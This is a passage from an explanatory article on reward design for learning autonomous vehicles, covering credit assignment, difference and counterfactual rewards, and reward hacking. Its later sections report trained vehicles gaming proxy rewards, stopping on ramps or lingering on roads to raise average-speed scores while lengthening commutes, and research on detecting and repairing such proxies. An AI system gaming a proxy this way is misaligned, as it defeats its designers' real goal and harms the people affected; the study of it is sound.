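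Competitive vehicles succeeded despite a less stable loss curve. Their rewards improved the most steeply, and they cut their own travel time by more than any other group. The difference in loss is partly due to scale, because their reward gives their own travel time a weight of 2, and doubling a quantity quadruples its squared errors.

### How far the result extends

All the runs use the same town, the same 1,200 drivers and the same 377 vehicles, so they do not show how the result would change with other trips or a different share of autonomous vehicles. The study also tests only one learning method. It tests no reward between the social one, which is almost selfish, and the altruistic one, so it does not show how much weight a vehicle must give its own time to prevent the harm. COeXISTENCE lists the work under "preliminary results".

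Akman and colleagues did not calculate the system optimum for Csömör, which would be very hard with three routes for each of 377 vehicles, so there is no benchmark for how well the altruists could have done. They also did not compare the trained altruists with vehicles that choose at random. The first days of training, when 99% of choices are random, could roughly serve as that comparison and show whether the altruists improved on chance.

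*RouteRL* adopts the same six behaviours and includes a map of Csömör, but its published examples use other places. In Manhattan, autonomous vehicles had shorter trips than human drivers under every behaviour tested, including the altruistic one, whereas in Csömör, altruistic vehicles had trips about 23% longer than human drivers'. The Manhattan result is only a ratio between the two groups, so it would be the same if everyone's trips had become longer, and *RouteRL* gives no figure for the whole system.

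The malicious behaviour has also had different results in different places. In Cologne, *RouteRL* replaced 40 of 100 drivers with malicious vehicles, which shortened their own trips and lengthened human drivers' trips. In Csömör, malicious vehicles lengthened both. The malicious vehicles had no direct reward for quick trips of their own in either place. The Cologne vehicles used training methods designed for teams that share a reward, and the streets were different, so either the training or the town could explain the contrast.

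*URB* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same project, suggests that the learning methods are often at fault. In its main test, 40% of drivers switch to autonomous vehicles, which train for 6,000 days to reduce delay. Across four standard methods and three road networks, many of the trained vehicles hardly beat random route choice. Only one method beat human drivers, in one town and not consistently. Vehicles that learned separately, like those in Csömör, did worse than human drivers. The success of the selfish vehicles in Csömör was therefore unusual, and may be partly due to the small size of the problem, which had only four trips with three routes each. *URB* also tests altruistic vehicles, in the French town of Gretz-Armainvilliers, but presents the result only as a graph, without figures to compare with Csömör's 7%.

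The experiments by Psarou and colleagues in Ingolstadt and Provins are the closest later work on vehicles that take other drivers into account. But they use a different learning method, and none of their vehicles has to learn only from an average over many drivers, so they neither confirm nor contradict the result from Csömör.

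## Why vehicles learn poorly from a reward shared by everyone

The altruistic vehicles in Csömör learned from a shared reward, which measures an outcome for a whole group. Their reward was the average travel time of the drivers around them. A shared reward matches the designer's goal, but it barely changes when one vehicle changes its route. Each vehicle therefore faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much one agent's action contributed to a result that many agents produced.

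### How long it takes to notice 20 seconds

The numbers in this example are invented. A vehicle chooses between two routes every day, and the worse one adds a combined 20 seconds to other drivers' trips. If the vehicle's reward is the average travel time of 200 vehicles, taking the worse route raises that average by 20/200 = 0.1 seconds. Weather, accidents and other drivers' choices make the same average vary by about 2 seconds from day to day.

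The vehicle compares its average result on one route with its average result on the other. After n trials of each, chance alone makes the two averages differ by about spread × √(2/n), where the spread is the standard deviation of the daily results. For the real effect to be twice that size, the vehicle needs

n = 8 × (spread / effect)²

With a spread of 2 and an effect of 0.1, a vehicle needs 3,200 trials of each route. At one trip a day, comparing two routes takes more than 17 years.

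A vehicle learns far more quickly from its own travel time. Suppose the worse route takes the vehicle 20 seconds longer, and its travel time varies by 20 seconds from day to day. The vehicle can then identify the faster route after trying each one eight times, which takes about two weeks. But its own travel time doesn't include the 20 seconds that other drivers lose, so a vehicle that learns only from its own trips will never find out about that delay.

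Using total travel time instead of the average doesn't help, because it multiplies both the effect and the spread by 200. Larger groups require more trials. With 400 vehicles and the same 2-second variation, the vehicle needs 12,800 trials of each route. It could reduce the number of trials by predicting part of the variation, for example from the number of cars already on the road. If that halved the spread in the group of 200, the vehicle would need 800 trials, still 100 times as many as with its own travel time.

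### Two hundred vehicles exploring at once

Other vehicles also add noise as they learn. Suppose traffic is otherwise steady, and each of the 200 vehicles chooses between a good route and one that adds 20 seconds to the total travel time. If they all choose at random, the others' choices make the average travel time vary by 0.7 seconds, seven times the effect of any one vehicle's choice. Each vehicle then needs about 400 trials of each route, or 800 days, to tell which is better.

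Exploring less does not shorten the comparison. If every vehicle takes the worse route on only 5% of days, the average varies by only 0.3 seconds, but each vehicle collects far fewer trials of the worse route. The two effects cancel, and the comparison still takes about 800 days. With 2,000 vehicles, it would take about 8,000 days.

The average travel time also drifts as the vehicles learn. If the share of vehicles on the worse route falls from 50% to 5%, the average falls by 9 seconds. A vehicle that mostly tried the good route early and the worse route later would therefore see lower averages when it took the worse one, and this drift would hide the 0.1 seconds that its own choice contributed. Vehicles that learn from their own travel time also face drift, but the effect they need to detect is much larger.

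In *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020) simulated traffic in Sioux Falls. Every learning method they tested began very far from the system optimum, which they attribute to the number of drivers exploring at once. Travel times fell steadily as the drivers began to use what they had learned.

### A reward that agrees with the goal and responds to the vehicle

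Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, set out two requirements for the rewards of agents that learn separately. (The idea is older than that date: Ramos and colleagues trace it to papers that the two published in 1999 and 2002.)

First, the reward must agree with the system's goal. Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" if a change by one agent alone raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the system's result. A shared reward meets this condition by definition, but selfish rewards don't, even though they add up to the system's result.

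The second requirement, "learnability", is that an agent can see the effect of its own actions in its reward. The shared reward does not meet this requirement, and Wolpert and Tumer expect that agents in a large network would probably be unable to learn their best strategies from it.

A difference reward is designed to meet both requirements. It equals the system's result minus the result had this agent been absent or taken a default action. Wolpert and Tumer call their version "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. Write G for the system's result, and hold everyone else's choices fixed. The difference between an agent's rewards for two actions, a and b, is

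D(a) − D(b) = [G(a) − G(absent)] − [G(b) − G(absent)]

= G(a) − G(b)

The result without the agent does not depend on the agent's action, so it cancels when comparing the rewards for two actions. The action that gives the agent the highest reward is therefore also best for the system. The proof holds for any network shape and any delay functions.

The subtraction also removes noise, because anything that happens the same way with or without the vehicle cancels out. In the earlier example, suppose the difference reward varies by 40 seconds from day to day for reasons the vehicle cannot predict. Because this reward includes the full 20-second delay to others, 32 trials of each route are enough, instead of 3,200.

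If G is the negative of total travel time, the difference reward is

−(own travel time + delay caused to others)

The difference reward is based on marginal cost measured for a whole vehicle, with β = 1. A vehicle that maximises this reward is a marginal-cost altruist and can do harm in the same ways, by making room for selfish drivers or by getting stuck with other altruists. Difference rewards make an altruistic objective easier to learn, but they do not change which traffic patterns are stable under it.

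Effects on later days cause a similar problem. If a vehicle's choice today leads human drivers to change their routes tomorrow, a reward based on today's traffic doesn't count that change. Wolpert and Tumer's full theory covers delayed effects by removing both the agent's action and everything it later influences. In their experiments, they ignored most delayed effects to keep the calculation manageable.

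### Experiments on Braess's paradox

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks. Their agents control routers, which pass packets of data along links whose cost rises with traffic, much as it does on roads. They compared two methods. In the first, each router has full knowledge of recent traffic and sends its packets along the path with the lowest cost for those packets. In the second, each router learns from a version of the difference reward, the network's total cost minus what the cost would be without any traffic to the same destination. The learning method is crude, as a router looks up the most similar past situation and predicts the same result.

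One test network has the shape of Braess's. The table gives the average cost per packet with and without the extra link:

| Traffic load | Cheapest path, no link | Cheapest path, with link | Difference reward, no link | Difference reward, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 31.0 | 55.6 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 61.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 87.4 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

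In light traffic, the link lowers costs under both methods. At a load of 4, it raises costs by 21% when routers choose the lowest-cost path and by less than 2% when they learn from the difference reward. Across the four networks tested, costs were up to 32% higher with the lowest-cost-path method than with the difference reward.

In these runs, however, a second program that knew the traffic on the whole network and calculated the reward exactly made about half of the decisions. Without that program, the learning routers did no better than the cheapest-path method on Braess's network, and did worse on a larger network where more routers had a choice of links. Wolpert and Tumer present the crude learning method as a handicap, and a better one might have needed less help. But the results mainly support the reward as a goal, and are weaker evidence that agents can easily learn from it.

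The experiments also compare the difference reward with selfish routing rather than a shared reward, so they do not test the claim that a shared reward is too noisy.

### Difference rewards for drivers

Grunitzki, De Oliveira Ramos and Cetertich Bazzan (2014), in *Individual versus Difference Rewards on Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice*, applied the idea to cars. They used the same learning method to train one group of simulated drivers on their own travel time and another on the difference reward. Overall travel time was lower with the difference reward. According to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), the two groups improved at a similar pace, and the group trained on the difference reward did better only in the final rounds of training.

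The advantage may shrink as the number of learners grows. *Aprendizado por reforço multiagente* (Grunitzki, 2014), a dissertation from the same year, compared the two rewards in two settings. The difference reward did significantly better in one, but the two rewards performed equally well in the setting with more drivers learning at once. Possibly a vehicle's effect on others is still hard to detect among many learners, or selfish routing was already close to the optimum, leaving little to gain.

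Ramos and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 15 road networks where travel times follow formulas. Their score is 100% when the average travel time matches the system optimum. Drivers with difference rewards averaged 99.7%, and drivers who learned from their own travel time averaged 90.7%. On the networks named after real places, the gap was much smaller:

| Network | Own travel time | Difference reward | Own travel time plus toll |
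|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 96.1% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Sioux Falls | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The last column shows the method that Ramos and colleagues propose, which adds a marginal-cost toll to each driver's travel time. Calculating a difference reward exactly takes a central authority that knows the whole state of traffic, but a driver can work out this toll from their own trip. Suppose a road's delay function is t₀ + pxᵏ. The delay that one driver causes others is then

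x × t′(x) = k × pxᵏ = k × (travel time − t₀)

In the Bureau of Public Roads formula, k is 4, so a driver whom traffic delays by one minute also delays other drivers by a combined four minutes. Ramos and colleagues prove that drivers who learn from this reward converge to the system optimum if they explore less and revise their estimates more slowly over time.

The shortcut avoids the credit assignment problem because the reward doesn't include the noise of a large average. But it works only if the delay a driver suffers indicates how much delay that driver causes. Where two streams of traffic cross, a car with priority may lose no time while making a line of other cars wait.

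### Selfish vehicles can also fail to learn

A vehicle learns more easily from its own travel time than from a shared reward, but it does not always succeed. Psarou and colleagues showed this early in 2025 on their toy network with 22 drivers, where traffic on the shorter route (Route 0) must give way to traffic on the longer one (Route 1). When all the drivers are human and use Route 0, the average trip takes 53.1 seconds, the lowest possible.

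Psarou and colleagues then replaced ten of the human drivers with selfish autonomous vehicles and trained them for 8,000 simulated days with each of seven standard methods. The other drivers did not change their routes. The best response for every vehicle was to copy the driver it had replaced, but with five of the seven methods the average trip ended up taking 67.0 to 71.8 seconds, or 26% to 35% longer than before. With the two most successful methods, the average trip took 54.0 and 57.4 seconds after long training.

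A single learning vehicle found the right route quickly with every method tested. Problems began with three to five learners, probably because of the junction. A vehicle that tries Route 1 holds up the vehicles on Route 0, which makes Route 0 look slower than it would be if nobody were exploring. The reward, although clear, therefore reflects temporary traffic conditions.

Two of the failed methods, VDN and QMIX, were designed to solve credit assignment. They learn a value for the whole team's actions and split it into a part for each agent. Vehicles averaged 68.0 seconds with VDN and 67.0 with QMIX, about the same as the 68.3 seconds for vehicles that learned separately. Psarou and colleagues suspect the methods failed because they are built for cooperation and these vehicles were selfish.

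When human drivers could also change their routes, the two methods that had succeeded failed too. Average trip times rose to 70.1 and 72.3 seconds as the system drifted towards a worse equilibrium. Psarou (2026) reports in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that selfish vehicles also failed to settle on the optimum in Ingolstadt.

### A counterfactual reward for 22 drivers

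In October 2025, Psarou and colleagues returned to the two-route network with a reward close to the difference reward. They measured the delay that each vehicle causes by rerunning the day without it, and set its reward to

−(own travel time) − β × Σ tanh(delay caused to each other driver)

Psarou and colleagues use the function tanh to stop extreme delays from dominating the reward. Tanh is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 for large ones. One version of the reward sums over only the other autonomous vehicles, and another sums over all drivers.

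They trained the vehicles with three methods. UCB keeps a running average for each route and gives extra credit to routes it has rarely tried. MAPPO trains the vehicles together, after which each chooses its route alone. IDQN is deep Q-learning with a separate network for each vehicle, as in Csömör. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training, with autonomous vehicles first and human drivers second:

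| Method | Selfish reward | Counting delay to autonomous vehicles | Counting delay to all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 / 65.1 | 57.9 / 51.7 | 57.9 / 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 / 64.4 | 57.8 / 51.9 | 57.7 / 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 / 70.3 | 56.8 / 50.9 | 59.2 / 51.7 |

Both groups had shorter trips with every method and either version of the new reward. The vehicles also learned faster, and with some methods they came close to the best pattern after about 100 days. The results were similar when Psarou and colleagues added random variation to the traffic.

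Sample measurements suggest why the new reward helps. One vehicle on Route 1 delayed a vehicle on Route 0 by 21 seconds. Another on Route 1 delayed the same vehicle by 9.6 seconds, even though it had set off later. Neither delay appears in the travel time of the vehicle that caused it. The new reward immediately penalises a vehicle that takes Route 1 for the delay it causes. As more vehicles leave Route 1, Route 0 becomes quicker, and the vehicles' own travel times then also favour it.

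The result reverses the harm from bad learning but does not improve on human traffic. With IDQN, the average over all 22 drivers fell from 67.5 to 53.6 seconds, but in the earlier study of the same network, it was 53.1 seconds before any autonomous vehicles arrived.

### Does the reward preserve equilibria?

The user equilibrium and the system optimum coincide in this network, so the experiment shows only that concern for others can speed up learning when nobody has to give anything up. Psarou and colleagues acknowledge in a 2026 conference version of the study that the two rarely coincide in complex systems.

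They also argue that the reward doesn't change the equilibria. They checked every route combination in the small network and found that its single equilibrium stayed the same for weights up to 100. But the general proof assumes "aligned externality", meaning that a switch that shortens a vehicle's own trip never lengthens other drivers' trips overall.

That assumption fails on Pigou's two roads, because a driver who moves to the quicker road slows down everyone already on it. A reward that left the selfish equilibrium unchanged would be useless on these roads, where altruism is meant to move traffic away from that equilibrium.

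If a vehicle's gain delays others, the proof guarantees only that its choice stays the same up to some value of the weight β. Suppose a switch saves a vehicle 10 seconds but causes long delays to three other drivers. Because tanh caps each delay at 1, the three count as about 3 in total, so the vehicle stops making the switch once β exceeds 10/3, or about 3.3. Most large networks have many such conflicts, although Psarou and colleagues suggest that their proof extends easily to larger networks.

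### Large delays count too little

When delays are measured in seconds, as in the published sample, tanh converts both a 21-second delay and a 9.6-second delay to 1.00, and a 1.2-second delay to 0.83. The reward therefore depends mostly on how many drivers a vehicle delays and hardly at all on how long they wait. Delaying one driver by a minute counts as 1, while delaying ten drivers by 2 seconds each counts as 9.6. A vehicle choosing between the two would delay the one driver by a minute, although this adds three times as much travel time in total.

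Wolpert and Tumer's proof also no longer applies, because the result without the vehicle cancels only if the reward is a plain difference. This reward applies tanh to each driver's difference before summing, so an action that raises the vehicle's reward can lower the system's result.

For the main experiments on the small network, Psarou and colleagues set β to 200. At that weight, delaying one other driver by a few seconds counts as much against a vehicle as 200 seconds of its own time, which is more than three times the length of a typical trip. Its own travel time hardly matters, so its objective is close to others-only. This did no harm here because the route that delayed others least was also the quickest. On the two roads where others-only drivers all crowd onto the slow route, the same weight would lengthen everyone's trips.

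On the small network, IDQN failed to reach the best pattern with a weight of β = 0.3, but reached it with all the larger weights tested.

### A gain of five seconds in Saint-Arnoult

Psarou and colleagues also tested the reward on the streets of Saint-Arnoult, where the user equilibrium and system optimum differ. Ten of the 111 drivers used autonomous vehicles, which trained for 300 days with UCB. The table gives total travel times in seconds:

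| | Selfish reward | Counting delay to autonomous vehicles | Counting delay to all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 111 drivers | 27,493.92 | 27,494.81 | 27,488.84 |
| The ten autonomous vehicles | 1,855.05 | 1,851.31 | 1,847.85 |
| The other 101 drivers | 25,638.87 | 25,643.50 | 25,640.99 |

(The last row is the difference between the other two.)

When vehicles counted the delay to all drivers, the total fell by 5 seconds, or 0.02%. With the selfish reward, the total had a standard deviation of 15.55 seconds, about three times the size of that drop, so the drop could easily be chance. When vehicles counted only the delay to one another, the total rose slightly.

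The autonomous vehicles as a group saved about 7 seconds, and the human drivers lost 2. Nearly all of the group's saving came from one vehicle, whose trip fell from 400.33 to 393.24 seconds. The gains and losses of the other nine almost cancelled out. Psarou and colleagues stress that more than half of the autonomous vehicles had shorter trips. Six of the ten did, but one of those six saved only 0.03 seconds.

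The small effect is not surprising, because the vehicles in Saint-Arnoult were nearly selfish. With the weight β set to 0.3, delaying another driver, for however long, counted as at most 0.3 seconds of the vehicle's own time. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger concern for others would have shortened or lengthened trips.

### The exact difference reward on real street networks

In their October 2026 study of Ingolstadt and Provins, Psarou and colleagues removed tanh from the formula. With β = 1, their reward equals the difference reward, so the two-line proof applies again. Yet total travel time in Provins increased at that weight.

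The proof helps narrow down the reasons. The human drivers had fixed habits, so they could not fill the space that altruists gave up. At β = 1, any single vehicle that raised its expected reward by changing route would also have lowered expected total travel time. So either the vehicles did not learn which routes gave them a higher expected reward, or they were stuck in a pattern that would have improved only if several changed routes at once.

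Noise could explain a failure to learn even with a difference reward. Subtracting the counterfactual cancels only what stays the same when the vehicle is removed. In a simulator that moves individual cars, removing one car can change who gets through a junction first, which changes who arrives first at the next one, and so on across the town. Added up over hundreds of drivers, these small changes could produce a large and erratic number. At β = 0.1, most of the reward would still come from the vehicle's own travel time, which is easier to learn from. Psarou and colleagues do not report how much the counterfactual term varied, so this explanation is untested.

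### The cost of counterfactual simulations

Psarou names the extra simulation the method requires as a key limitation. The 2026 study tries to reduce it by giving the social reward only to the vehicles whose choice of route most affects total travel time. To find them, Psarou and colleagues simulated 800,000 combinations of routes in Ingolstadt. For each vehicle, they calculated the average total travel time on the days it took each of its four routes, and ranked the vehicles by how much those averages differed.

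This ranking is brute-force credit assignment from a group-wide total. A vehicle learning from a shared reward has to make the same comparison with a few thousand days of experience instead of 800,000.

The table shows results for 40% autonomous vehicles and β = 0.1. The last column is the reduction in the average trip compared with all-human traffic:

| Vehicles with the social reward | Counterfactual simulations | Average trip shorter by |
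|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50% |
| All | 4.14 million | 0.88% |
| Most influential 50% | 2.07 million | 0.81% |
| Most influential 40% | 1.66 million | 0.76% |
| Most influential 10% | 0.42 million | 0.61% |
| Random 10% | 0.42 million | 0.54% |

Rewarding the top 40% of vehicles takes about 2.5 million simulations, including the 800,000 for the ranking, instead of 4.1 million. It keeps about two thirds of the extra improvement, although all these results varied by about 0.4 percentage points between repetitions. The ranking itself added little, since choosing the most influential 10% of vehicles was only slightly better for the system than choosing a random 10%.

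The benefits are also uneven, because owners whose cars happen to affect traffic more would gain less. When only the most influential 10% had the social reward, their trips were no shorter than before autonomous vehicles arrived, while the selfish vehicles' trips were 4.2% shorter.

Another way to avoid dividing credit among learners is to have a central system recommend the routes. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) uses a reward based on each traveller's marginal travel time, calculated from the delay functions of the roads on the route. This method needs no counterfactual simulations, but its delay functions must be accurate. In their early 2025 study, Psarou and colleagues warn that central control of routes would require travellers to share their destinations.

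Vehicles that depend on counterfactual simulations have to train in a simulator, because nobody can rerun a real morning's traffic with one car missing. The same study argues that no existing simulator is good enough for this. Simulated drivers leave at the same time every day for the same destination, while real drivers change their plans, stay at home and respond to traffic in ways that researchers cannot yet model well. Even a vehicle that learns exactly how much it delays simulated drivers could therefore misjudge how much it delays real ones.

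## Rewards that improve a traffic measure without shortening trips

If a reward measures the wrong thing, vehicles may learn it well and make traffic worse as their scores rise. The best-studied example is average speed. When cars can enter and leave a road, vehicles can raise its average speed by keeping other cars off it, so a higher average speed doesn't necessarily mean shorter trips.

### A blocked ramp

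The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty cars a minute arrive on a 900-metre stretch of main road, and two more a minute join from a ramp at its start. Merging slows everyone to 15 metres per second, so the stretch takes a minute. Then an autonomous vehicle stops at the end of the ramp and blocks it for ten minutes. Cars on the main road speed up to 20 metres per second and get through in 45 seconds. Meanwhile, 20 cars queue to merge. The ramp has room for three, so the other 17 wait in the streets behind it.

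| | Ramp open | Ramp blocked for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed, main road only (m/s) | 15 | 20 |
| Average speed, main road and ramp (m/s) | 15 | 16.7 |
| Average speed, everyone including the streets behind (m/s) | 15 | 8.6 |
| Total travel time of the 220 drivers (minutes) | 220 | 270 |

(The speeds in the last column are for the end of the ten minutes.)

The 200 drivers on the main road save 15 seconds each, or 50 minutes in all. The 20 drivers from the ramp wait five minutes on average, or 100 minutes in all. Total travel time therefore rises by 50 minutes, even if everyone from the ramp gets through in a minute once it reopens.

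Counting the cars on the ramp does not fix the measure. Only three stopped cars fit there, compared with 15 fast ones on the main road, so the average still goes up.

Blocking the ramp for only two minutes would have cut total travel time by six minutes, because 40 drivers on the main road would have saved 15 seconds each while four drivers at the ramp waited a minute on average. A five-minute hold would have saved no time overall. But the average speed on the main road is 20 metres per second in either case, so a reward based on that speed gives the vehicle no incentive to reopen the ramp.

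Holding cars back can help on real roads too. According to *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021), adding cars to a road that already carries its maximum flow congests it, and fewer cars then get through. *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023) includes this "capacity drop" in its simulation of a bottleneck. Forbidding vehicles from ever holding others up would therefore prevent some useful behaviour.

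### Average speed against outflow

*Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) showed that learning vehicles exploit average speed as a reward, raising it without shortening trips. Earlier research had used average speed to measure congestion in open road networks, which are simulated roads that vehicles join and leave. The simulator lets a car in only when there is space, so a vehicle that slows down just after entering can keep others out. The average does not include the cars still waiting to enter.

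Cui and colleagues instead proposed measuring outflow, the number of vehicles that leave the network per hour. Keeping cars out eventually lowers outflow, because only cars that have entered the network can leave it.

They compared the measures on a 700-metre highway with a 200-metre ramp. Each hour, 2,000 cars were due to enter on the highway and 200 on the ramp. One in ten highway cars was autonomous, and a single neural network controlled up to five of them at once. After training, each version drove through 100 simulations:

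| Reward | Cars leaving per hour | Cars entering per hour | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all human drivers) | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.3 |
| Average speed | 1,379 | 1,408 | 19.3 |
| Outflow | 1,804 | 1,865 | 16.2 |
| Earlier speed-based reward | 1,725 | 1,769 | 19.0 |

When vehicles were rewarded for average speed, traffic moved more than twice as fast as with human drivers, but 11% fewer cars got through. About 790 of the 2,200 cars due each hour did not get onto the road, compared with about 475 in human traffic. When vehicles were rewarded for outflow, 16% more cars got through than with human drivers, and traffic still moved more than twice as fast.

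The last row shows that a speed-based reward does not always lead to blocking. The reward in that row, taken from an earlier benchmark, favours speeds close to a target and penalises autonomous vehicles for following too closely. It improved all three figures.

Average speed can also make a failed experiment look successful. Cui and colleagues simulated a much longer road, a stretch of Interstate 696 in Michigan, and trained up to 30 vehicles with the outflow reward. The vehicles learned badly. Outflow fell from 937 cars an hour with human drivers to 367, but average speed rose from 16.3 to 19.6 metres per second, the highest of any method tested on that road.

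### A reward for staying on the road

In another version of the experiment, each autonomous vehicle had its own reward. When that reward was only the average speed of all traffic, outflow fell to 271 cars an hour and average speed fell to 1.5 metres per second. Recordings showed an autonomous vehicle stopping to let merging cars pass at full speed.

The cause was that a vehicle collected the reward at every time step until it left the road. Suppose all traffic moves at 14 metres per second. A vehicle crosses the 700 metres in 50 seconds and collects 14 × 50 = 700 points. At 7 metres per second it needs 100 seconds and collects 7 × 100 = 700 points, so going faster gains it nothing. A vehicle that stays for a whole run of 1,000 seconds, in traffic averaging 1.54 metres per second, collects 1,540 points. (This calculation ignores any discount on later rewards.)

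Cui and colleagues found two changes to the reward that worked about equally well. A bonus for leaving the road raised outflow to 1,745 cars an hour. Replacing the average speed with a penalty for each moment the vehicle itself spent on the road raised it to 1,750. The second reward is purely selfish, yet it produced more than six times the outflow of the purely collective one.

### Larger networks stopped merging

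Average speed can mislead even when it includes every stopped car. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) showed this in a study of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward while doing badly at what its designers wanted. The reward in such cases is a proxy, or stand-in, for a goal that is harder to measure or train on.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards for tasks in traffic, pandemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game. They trained agents on each one and scored the agents on the true goal. To see whether more capable agents behave differently, they varied the size of the neural networks, and in some tasks the length of training or the precision of the agents' actions and observations.

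In the main traffic task, autonomous vehicles on a ramp merge onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true goal is short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy reward uses average speed instead of commute time. Vehicles controlled by small neural networks merged and slowed the highway slightly, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the highway cars far outnumbered the stopped ones, but the average commute became much longer.

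The stopped vehicle gives up its own trip so that others can go faster, which might look considerate to a passing driver, but it loses more time than they save.

As the neural networks grew, the proxy score jumped and the true score dropped abruptly at a certain size, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and found it for four of the nine proxies, three of them in traffic. In the remaining traffic case, where the reward gave too little weight to smooth driving, the true score did not fall. Pan and colleagues also tried to flag bad drivers automatically by comparing them with a trusted one. On the ramp task, their best detector ranked a bad driver as more suspicious than an acceptable one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

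"Larger" here means larger than the trusted driver, which had a single hidden layer of four units in this task. The jump is therefore weak evidence of the size at which a modern driving system would change its behaviour. It does show that testing a reward with a weak learner cannot establish that the reward is safe for a stronger one.

### Repairs for a bad proxy

Later researchers have used the ramp task mainly to test ways of limiting the damage from a flawed reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* that average speed seems a reasonable reward at first because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the autonomous vehicles drive like humans. This correlation no longer holds once the vehicles are trained to increase average speed, because they create situations that human drivers almost never do, such as a car parked indefinitely on a ramp.

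Vehicles trained on speed did much worse than human-like driving on a score based on total commute time, where values closer to zero are better. They scored −57.38 (in thousands), compared with −2.28 for human-like driving and −0.93 for vehicles trained on the true goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to train vehicles to maximise

proxy score − λ × √(distance from human-like driving)

The distance (a chi-squared divergence) compares how often the vehicle and a human-like driver end up in each situation and take each action. It grows steeply when the vehicle keeps reaching situations that are rare in human driving. In the theory, λ is lower when the proxy and the true goal are more closely correlated in human-like driving. The best λ tested raised the score to −1.15, about halfway from the score for human-like driving to a perfect score of zero. But that λ was chosen by checking results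 against the true goal, which a designer with only a proxy could not do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train vehicles to maximise the score under the least favourable reward that has a given correlation with the proxy in ordinary driving. On the traffic task, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A second version assumes that the true goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. Its advantage shrank when the researchers scored it on features missing from that list, which in the traffic task meant commute time.

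People can also correct a reward by comparing examples. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), vehicles first train on the proxy. A judge then compares their driving with a reference driver's, the software learns a correction that mostly lowers rewards the proxy had set too high, and the cycle repeats. The repaired traffic reward produced better driving than the reference and held up under longer training. However, traffic was the only one of four tasks in which the method never beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin. The judge was a program that scored whole runs by the true goal, but a human judge who watched only the highway might prefer runs in which vehicles block the ramp.

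A designer may even state the flawed measure as the objective. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes a plain-language description of a traffic goal that puts "the collective speed of all cars" first. The description allows one autonomous vehicle to wait briefly on the ramp to prevent a jam, and favours slowing one car if ten others can then keep up a high speed. It also warns against leaving cars stuck, but it doesn't specify how much time the one car may lose or the ten must save. If the ten save two seconds each and the one loses five minutes, total travel time rises by 280 seconds.

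### Whose delay goes uncounted

Other substitutes for total travel time leave out different drivers:

| What the measure covers | Delay it leaves out | How a vehicle could shift delay there |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles nearby | Drivers outside the measured area or period | Hold traffic back before it reaches the measured area |
| The vehicle's own fleet | Everyone outside the fleet | Take gaps that force human drivers to brake |
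| Completed trips | Drivers still travelling or waiting when counting stops | Keep slow trips from finishing |

Measures of nearby traffic are common because sensors have a limited range. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) considers a reward for traffic lights based on the average speed of vehicles within sensor range. A queue that starts beyond the last sensor does not lower this reward. The five-minute reward window in Csömör set a similar limit in time. One of Pan and colleagues' proxies counted speed only near the merge, and it also led to an abrupt drop in the true score. They also give the example of a city that monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

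*Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (2026) trains autonomous vehicles to pass a bottleneck with a "global reward" that, despite its name, is the average speed of the autonomous vehicles alone. A bonus for getting through and a penalty for driving very slowly discourage them from stopping, but neither counts the time that human drivers lose.

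Such a measure can also give a low score to a vehicle that helps traffic. In *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive speed controllers in mixed autonomy condition* (2024), the controlled vehicle drove 27% slower, a failure if judged by its own speed, but average speed across the traffic behind it rose by 17%. When the researchers prioritized the vehicle's speed, it still broke up some waves of braking, but its sudden speed changes caused new disturbances.

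Counting only completed trips leaves out the longest delays. On the blocked ramp, every driver who finishes within the ten minutes has a 45-second trip, so the average completed trip is 25% shorter than before. That average excludes the 20 drivers who are still waiting. The longer a vehicle holds them up, the less likely they are to finish before the count ends.

### Do better measures solve the problem?

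One reply is that the designers simply chose a poor measure. Cui and colleagues' results support this, because switching from average speed to outflow turned an 11% loss of traffic into a 16% gain. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which discusses many cases of reward hacking, separates flaws in the reward from gaps in the simulated environment, but notes that the two overlap. Blocked entry involves both, so a designer can change the reward or make the simulator count cars waiting to enter. Lengthening the simulated road is not enough. On Interstate 696, with more than three kilometres of highway before the merge, the badly trained vehicles still cut entries from 2,185 cars an hour to 562.

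Outflow has weaknesses of its own. On a road in a steady state,

cars on the road = cars leaving per minute × minutes per trip

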